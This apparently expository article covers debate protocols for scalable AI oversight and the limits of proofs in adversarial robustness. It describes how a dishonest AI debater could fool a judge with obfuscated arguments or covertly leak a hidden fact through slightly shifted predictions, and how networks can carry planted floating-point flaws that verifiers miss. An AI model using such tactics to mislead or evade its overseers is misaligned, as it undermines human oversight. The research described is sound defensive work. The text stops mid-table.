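| An honest debater knew that one of two claims was false, but not which. | Debaters can make one probability depend on the answer to an earlier question. |

The theorem did not reveal most of these flaws, because in a mathematical model of a computation every statement has one exact meaning and nobody can change the subject. People had to hold real debates to discover how much a dishonest debater could gain from vagueness.

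Sometimes a practical repair also led to a stronger theorem. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions instead. AI systems can be copied, and Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examining a saved copy extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. The new result still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

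### The argument they could not repair

Barnes and Christiano then found a flaw they could not fix. A dishonest debater could give what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake ought to be able to point to it.

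They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. An honest debater can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime, and can prove that the test is reliable, but the test does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than $X$.
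- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than $X$.

At least one of these claims must be false. The honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the disputed range in two again. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof of the test contains a mistake somewhere, so the two sides look much alike to the judge.

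Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about the physics problems. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they had studied, they could build an obfuscated argument that the judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

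They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, the dishonest debater picks some statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Exactly one of the claims $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ is false. If $A$ is true, then $A \Rightarrow F$ is false because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, then $A \Rightarrow F$ is true because an implication with a false premise always holds. The debater can defend each of the two claims in the same way, using a new statement of uncertain truth. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and exactly one is false, but the debater does not need to know which one.

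A judge who checks 10 random steps in an argument of 1,000 steps will find a single flaw only 1% of the time. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw, ten clean checks would lower that only to about 49.7%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps. But if the argument could fail only when at least 100 of its steps were wrong, ten checks would expose a bad argument about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or would still hold despite many mistakes.

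Banning long and fragile arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two honest arguments about the physics problems had around 30 parts each when they were less than half filled in. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single part, which is difficult for someone who cannot do the physics.

The experiments were informal. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The researchers also helped as debaters and may not have found the best replies.

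### Did theory or experiment find the problem?

Barnes and Christiano write that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The theorists had recognised that the best play might take more computing power than any debater has, and that debate might then fail. But in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that obfuscated arguments were "found first in empirics", in the experiments Barnes ran after he hired her at OpenAI.

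Theorists knew that honest play could be too hard for some questions. The experiments showed that a dishonest debater could make it too hard on purpose, in plain English, for ordinary physics questions. Barnes and Christiano say that this was the only new part of their finding, but it matters a great deal in practice, because a method that fails whenever a debater chooses to be confusing would not be useful, even though one that fails only on a few cryptographic puzzles might be.

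The flaw was in an assumption of the 2018 theorem, as it was in Bloch's binary search. Anyone could read the assumption, but they could not learn from the theorem how often it would matter. Irving says that once the experiments had revealed the problem, it was easy to describe mathematically, and most of the theory since then has been an attempt to solve it.

### Writing out every step

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to make the debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that the honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

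*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a later post about this work, gives the simplest version of the protocol. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws in their methods. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. Debater A writes down every step of the review and predicts what a person would say about each study. Debater B points to one step it considers wrong. A person checks that step, and A wins if the step is correct. Even if the review covers 1,000 studies, the person judges only one.

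The theorem includes both soundness and completeness. Let $V = 1$ mean that the judge accepts the answer "yes". There are fixed numbers $c$ and $s$, one above a half and the other below it, such that

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if the correct answer is yes:}\quad & \Pr[V=1] \ge c > \tfrac12,\\
\text{if the correct answer is no:}\quad & \Pr[V=1] \le s < \tfrac12.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds for an honest A against any opponent, and the second holds for an honest B against any opponent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer.

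People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the main version of the theorem treats each human judgement as random. A has to predict the probability of each answer, and B can object if a prediction is too far off. The proof also requires that if every probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$, for some fixed number $K$.

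The number of human judgements in this version does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the protocol with all its constants. If B objects, the judge needs $192\,d^2 \ln 100$ separate judgements of the disputed step, where $d$ is at least $150K$. With $K = 1$, that is at least about 20 million. The constants simplify the proof, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce them, but as the protocol stands, nobody could run it with people.

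Another drawback is that A has to write out the whole argument. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but explaining each step to a person would take another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. A could instead write out the 1,000 short steps and explain only one that B chooses, which takes 2,000 steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this brings the original problem back. A can give 1,000 short steps of which exactly one is wrong, and B may not know which one to choose.

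The post suggests letting B test A on similar problems whose answers B already knows. In the RSA example, B could multiply two large primes and ask A to find a factor of the result. If A failed, the judge would learn that A could not check the kind of claim it was making. This works only for some problems.

A reader of *Debate update* had already suggested that both debaters write out their arguments in full and quote from each other's. Someone replied that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down. The 2023 theorem is a precise, proven version of this idea, and it has the same limit.

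### What the Lean proof covers

The DeepMind library contains a machine-checked Lean proof of the main theorem from the 2023 paper. The proof shows that an honest debater wins with the stated probability against any opponent if the protocol and human judgement work as defined. The Lean version defines the sensitivity limit slightly differently from the paper, which makes its theorem a little stronger.

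The Lean proof covers only part of the paper's result. It leaves out how much memory the debaters need and measures computation only by the number of questions about human judgement. So although the theorem's name includes "doubly-efficient", the claim that honest debaters need only a realistic amount of computing power still depends partly on the written proof.

Even a complete Lean proof would not verify the most uncertain assumptions. It could not show that people's answers have fixed probabilities regardless of how a debater phrases the question. It also would not cover how developers would use the trained systems. People judge the disputed steps during training, but under the plan that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, no person judges anything afterwards, and users trust A's answer unless B objects.

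### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which debaters can again explain only part of a long argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) calls the protocol's two players Alice and Bob. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and does not have to find a flaw in the argument.

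The current version works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims that are supposed to settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. If these imply that Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points on average. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
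6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim in place of the original claim.
7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that person's answer.

Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. Both players know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick the false one and would fail nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that they cannot all be true. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the main claim is false.

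Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's numbers. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when it is true and loses 0.9 points when it is false, so on average she gains

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't. Her only other payment is a small one at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

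If Alice is honest and Bob lies, the rules have to reward Alice. Bob can keep his probabilities consistent with his first lie for a while, but in the last round a person gives the true answer. The possible reward grows each round, so Alice wins more when Bob's probabilities are checked against that answer than she could have lost in earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare Bob to a programmer who reviews a colleague's code. Finding a bug in one enormous function is hard, but the reviewer can easily say that the function probably has bugs and ask for tests. To get approval, the colleague then has to supply enough tests to convince the reviewer.

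### The stability assumption

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong conclusion}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

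even if the errors are arranged in the worst possible way.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If a random quarter were wrong, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of error and the claim would fail 100% of the time. The claim's chance of failure is four times each study's chance of error, so the argument is stable with $\rho = 4$.

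An argument is much more fragile when every step has to be right. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has only a 0.1% chance of error, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. Here $\rho = 1000$, so the protocol saves no work over reading the whole argument. It saves work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct. Completeness therefore requires stability, but soundness does not. Without stability, the method may reject true claims, but it will still not reward false ones on average. Philipp made a similar choice for his certificate checkers.

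Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each judgement. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, but if all three come from the same survey, the majority may be right only 90% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge more questions cannot establish that evidence is independent. If developers rebuild a fragile argument using evidence they wrongly assume is independent, the mistake affects safety as well as usefulness.

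The soundness proof also has limits. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for building that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the strategy in some other way. The proof's upper bound on the size of Bob's strategy grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. Going from three subclaims to ten makes the bound about seven million times larger, though a practical strategy could be far smaller.

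### A mistake in the theorem

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each subclaim is true.

The probability that a subclaim is false can be very different from the probability that it is false given that the other subclaims are true. In the obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, each has a 10% chance of being false, but if the other nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. A condition on one of these probabilities can therefore allow arguments that a condition on the other would rule out.

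Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired it and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol. Its acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but they do not credit Lean with finding this error. Trying to write a complete formal proof of the old theorem would probably have exposed the error. Experiments with debaters probably would not have, because they test the protocol rather than its proof.

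### Barnes, Pfau and Irving on what the theorem changes

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, Barnes commented that the technical work had impressed her. But she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a little misleading. She expected the title to change, but it is the same in the 2026 version.

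Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked her to explain. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. He thought most people who knew of the problem did not know this, so the theorem should be significant news to them. He also wondered whether she thought the proof that Bob has a good strategy was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to avoid being fooled, but it is hard to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*.

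She saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because an honest debater can usually find a stable argument instead. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there was one. An honest debater could then win with a long and fragile argument that it understands.

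Irving agreed with her and said he wanted more experiments with people. The theorem removes the reward for obfuscation, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

Other readers asked about assumptions that are easy to miss. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the proof assumes the two have the same knowledge and similar abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments Bob cannot answer. Another reader asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. Irving said this could make the method fail no matter how well the debate worked. He was particularly worried about using such methods for safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

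### One AI system instead of two

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. They ask whether a single untrusted system could convince a judge instead.

Cryptographers have long known that a single powerful system can prove to a weak verifier the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But their method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody can describe human judgement that way. Researchers turned to debate partly because it does not need such a description.

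Chen and colleagues show that one AI system is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. Suppose that share is 1%. If the system falsifies more than that, a judge who checks 300 judgements at random has a more than 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If it falsifies less, the result is still correct. The protocol also has to stop the system from changing the questions, and most of the paper is about how to do this. Another of their protocols works when the human judgements or other outside data follow a simple algebraic pattern.

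Not every computation can have such a protocol. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that if the result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check them all. This is the same difficulty as finding one flaw in 1,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right means little. That is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but less so for a contract or a computer program, where one wrong detail can ruin the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced their 2023 protocol with the example of laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma had cost millions of dollars. A hidden backdoor is similar, since someone can plant one by changing very little.

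### Honest debates that leak information

All these theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, show that a debater can lead the judge to the right verdict and still do something nobody wanted. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater who also wants the judge to blame the bridge's owners can win by telling the truth, but choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

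In a simpler example, a program must find any one marked entry in a long list. If a hidden fact is true, three-quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list, and if it is false, only one-quarter are. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but the position of the one the program returns is also a clue to the hidden fact.

Their theorems apply this to the 2023 protocol, in which debater A predicts the probability of each step. A can raise every prediction by a small amount $\Delta$ if the hidden fact is true, and lower it by the same amount if it is false. As long as $\Delta$ is less than $1/(16d)$, B has no good grounds to object, and A's chance of winning hardly changes. But over $T$ steps, the information that A reveals grows at least in proportion to

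$$\Delta^2\,T,$$

until the judge could work out the hidden fact.

This channel is slow. With $d = 150$, A can shift each prediction by only about 0.04 percentage points, and $\Delta^2 T$ takes nearly six million steps to reach 1. A debater could probably reveal much more by choosing which true evidence to present, as in the bridge example, but the theorems do not measure that. Holland and colleagues did not test whether trained models use either channel.

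They propose letting B object to a pattern as well as to a single step. If A's predictions over the last $W$ steps are too high or too low on average, B can ask the judge to check them all. This can expose shifts larger than about $1/(d\sqrt{W})$, so $W$ must exceed 256 to catch the shifts that the original rules allow. Checking more steps gives the judge more work, and the change guards only against this way of leaking information.

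The proofs of honesty are correct, but the specification of honesty omits this harm. Red-teamers who counted only wrong verdicts would also miss it. Holland and colleagues found it by asking what else a debater could want and writing that down as a second goal. This is a useful way to look for omissions in any specification.

### Debates between today's models

Most recent experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several that found some signs that debate helps judges answer standard sets of questions more accurately. But Irving said in his exchange with Barnes that the experiments since hers had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Their failure to find the problem is therefore poor evidence that it has gone away.

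Models' limited abilities are part of the reason. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points, but Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy falls and the debate breaks down after a couple of turns. Experiments with models that cannot sustain a long argument cannot show whether a stronger model would win by obfuscation. This is why Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, wants mathematical models of stronger debaters as well as experiments. He also said that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments yet, and that other methods that use AI to help supervise AI could run into them too.

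The corrected paper of July 2026 still lists training language models with prover-estimator debate as future work. The theory does make a testable prediction that if the players know the answers to their own subclaims and the arguments are stable, Alice's average score should rise above a known level when training succeeds. If it stays below that level, the developers know that something has gone wrong, but not whether Alice was dishonest or her arguments were too fragile.

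Barnes wants such experiments to use well-trained human judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer almost every time. Many studies test only whether debate does better than some alternative, which a method can do while still failing often. Pfau suggests a set of questions for measuring how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would be likely to contain. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

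## What happened when proofs met attacks in robustness and privacy?

Debate has detailed theorems but few demanding experiments. Researchers have spent years producing both for methods that protect image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures and for methods that train models without revealing whose data was used. Attackers broke many defences that their designers had tested and trusted. Proofs prevented some of these failures, but attackers then found flaws in the proofs' assumptions and definitions.

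### What is an adversarial example?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that looks the same to people but gets a wrong label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it by two conditions. If $x$ is the original picture, $c^*(x)$ its true label and $c$ the classifier, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when

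$$D(x,x') \text{ is small} \quad\text{and}\quad c(x') \ne c^*(x).$$

$D$ is some measure of distance between pictures. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. These numbers usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. One common distance is the largest change to any single number. Another, the $\ell_2$ distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many tests let an attacker change every number by up to 0.031, or about eight of the original brightness levels, a change people can hardly see.

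### Three rounds of broken defences

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues left out two other ICLR defences, which came with proofs.

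Seven of the nine defences had the same weakness. Most attack programs look for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which shows how small changes to the picture affect the classifier's error. These defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness, so the usual programs failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each defence (adaptive attacks) and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For the six, accuracy on attacked pictures fell to between 0% and 9%.

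The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. With one of them, the classifier still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly. Its designers' claims held up, so the attacks also helped show which approach worked.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) explains that a defence can show none of the five signs and still have useless gradients.

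By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether these defences were robust in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen from leading conferences and broke all of them, at least in part. Many of the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence was built to hide gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that this does not work.

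Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. But the team reported on every defence they picked, and all the designers who replied agreed that the attacks worked. The attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate this work. That may be less true now that AI agents can adjust their tests to each result.

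The designers had tried and failed to break their own defences, but this was weak evidence that the defences were secure, because an attacker needs only one successful method and can choose it after learning how the defence works.

### Randomised smoothing

This record led some researchers to look for provable defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that testing a defence can show only that a particular attack failed. Their method gives each picture a certificate, a guarantee that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the label.

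The method starts with any classifier $f$. It makes many copies of a picture $x$, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and asks $f$ to label them all. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise follows a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

Suppose an attacker shifts the picture by a distance $d$. The noisy copies of the original and of the shifted picture form two clouds of points. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds almost coincide, so $f$ has to give nearly the same mix of labels to both. The remaining step is to calculate how much the mix could change in the worst case.

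Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, A, and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up, B. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible $f$ separates the labels with flat boundaries at right angles to the attacker's shift. The share of A then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, and the share of B rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. Since $\Phi$ always increases, A stays ahead as long as

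$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

Solving for $d$ gives the certified radius, the distance within which the label cannot change:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64. An attacker could change one number in the picture by up to 163 brightness levels, or a hundred numbers by 16 levels each, without affecting the label. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

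The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for a network of any size. But nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per full-size photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate.

A smoothing certificate is therefore part proof and part test. The test is unusually trustworthy because the tester generates the noise, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the distribution in the theorem. This is rarely true when people test a chatbot.

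The number of samples still limits the radius, for the same reason that 3,000 clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Even if all $n$ copies get label A, the true $p_A$ could be as low as about $1 - 6.9/n$ at this level of confidence. With 100,000 copies, the radius can be at most $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies, even for a classifier that never made a mistake.

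Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that get the right label and a certificate of at least a given radius.

| Radius ($\ell_2$) | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) later raised the figure for the smallest radius from 49% to 56% with adversarial training.

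Inside the certified radius, the certificate rules out a wrong label, but it does not rule out a refusal. The program that samples noisy copies declines to answer when the two leading labels are nearly tied, and an attacker may be able to cause this on purpose.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Other certificates come from verifiers, programs that analyse a network's weights and try to prove that no allowed change to the input alters the label. Most verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0, because the computer cannot store $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it down. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1 in both.

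Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in verification. They trained networks to be robust, checked them with the verifier MIPVerify, and then found adversarial examples within limits where MIPVerify had reported none. The networks had nothing planted in them. However, Jia and Rinard had to adjust the original pictures until the verifier could only just certify them, so the result doesn't mean that a typical certificate is wrong.

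A dishonest trainer can do much more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built handwritten-digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on how the computer rounds. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had an accuracy of 98.11% in seven of eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size, and 0.11% in the eighth.

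They tested eight well-known verifiers on four such networks. One verifier ran in three configurations, so there were ten set-ups in all. Every set-up caught one of the planted flaws and missed at least two, and six missed three. One of the flaws that every set-up missed never appeared in any of the eight combinations, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it because another computer might trigger it.

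These proofs rely on a false assumption, as did the proof of the binary search that failed on very long lists. A simple test on the computer where the network was going to be used would have shown that it got nearly every digit wrong. An attacker could make the flaw harder to notice by having it also depend on a rare input, and then neither the proof nor a quick test would reveal it.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. They think building one would require knowing exactly how the computer that runs the network rounds numbers and in what order it adds them. A network that uses only whole numbers would avoid much of the difficulty.

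### A valid certificate for a wrong label

A certificate can also be correct and still mislead. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) altered pictures by much more than the certified radius, but in ways that people hardly notice. The certified classifiers mislabeled the altered pictures and issued strong certificates for them. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed only that small further changes would not affect the wrong label.

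A certificate covers the picture the classifier receives, and the classifier cannot detect whether someone has already tampered with it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) shows that certificates can help an attacker. Its attack used the information in them to find the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks did.

The underlying problem is that $\ell_2$ distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures look the same. Suppose someone brightens a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by five levels out of 255. Most people would not notice, but the photograph has 150,528 numbers, so the distance is

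$$\frac{5}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 7.6,$$

about twelve times the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. If an attacker changes every number by the usual limit of 0.031, the distance is about 12. To stay within 0.64 while changing every number equally, the attacker would have to keep each change below half a brightness level.

The specification is flawed because people want the right label on any picture that looks like a cat to them, but the certificate only guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain distance of the original picture. A classifier that labels every picture a cat would get a certificate with an unlimited radius, much as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a careless specification for sorting. Researchers avoid this particular problem in tests by counting a certificate only if the label is also correct, but they can't do this when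 the classifier is in use because they don't know the true labels.

Some researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes. One benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. Verifiers can now settle nearly all of its cases, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers did on 3,618 questions. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered all 18 questions about it. Each of those questions concerned one picture and a set of pixels an attacker might change, so even 18 proofs are little evidence of how the network handles other pictures.

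Verifiers have become much faster. One test set has 186 questions about small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Some of these questions originally took days to solve, and a few runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question.

Besides being large, most current language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to analyse. The competition included two small transformers for labelling pictures, each with fewer than 80,000 weights, compared with billions in a language model. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 questions about them, partly because its developers, who set these questions, had left out the easiest ones.

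Robust classifiers are also still much less accurate than ordinary ones. The table gives results for three networks that researchers trained so that verifiers could prove properties of them. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small pictures in 10 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Pictures | Largest change to any number | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
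|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The best defence that Athalye and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 in 2018 classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, with almost the same limit as in the second row. The certified figure in 2026 is 35.5%. These figures are not directly comparable, because a stronger attack could lower the 47%, while the 35.5% holds against any attack if the proofs are correct.

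Smoothing can handle larger networks, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method needs a lot of computing power and that its certified radii are usually smaller than changes people cannot see. The paper concludes that no current defence is at once scalable, provable and robust against the attacks that matter for deployed AI systems.

The competition's closest example to a chatbot safeguard is a pair of tiny networks that classify sentences. One recognises questions about whether the speaker is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. For each of 1,080 test cases, the researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, drew a box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network labels every point in the box correctly. The best tools reached an answer in every case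 and found a wrongly labelled point in 662 (61%).

This may be less alarming than it sounds, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. A real rewording that nobody thought of could lie outside the box, where the proofs do not apply. The proofs also cover only the tiny networks, with about 4,000 weights each, not the language model that produces the numbers.

### Who checks the verifiers?

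Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

As with Philipp's solvers, the organisers can check a counterexample but not a claim that none exists. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the small transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT may be better at transformers, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the people who set those problems had removed most images for which they could find an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that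 a separate program can check.

Rounding caused trouble here as well. To compensate for rounding errors, the judges used to accept counterexamples that slightly exceeded the allowed change. In principle, one tool could prove that no counterexample existed while another produced one, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the altered input has had to stay strictly within the limits, and the judges have run every network with one fixed version of the software. This makes the results repeatable, but a network might still behave differently elsewhere.

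### Do verifiers find failures that attacks miss?

The competition also allows a direct comparison of attacks and formal analysis. One entrant, SuperSimple, uses only a standard gradient-based attack to look for counterexamples. The table compares the number it found with the most that any tool found.

| Questions about | Most failures found by any tool | Failures found by SuperSimple's attack |
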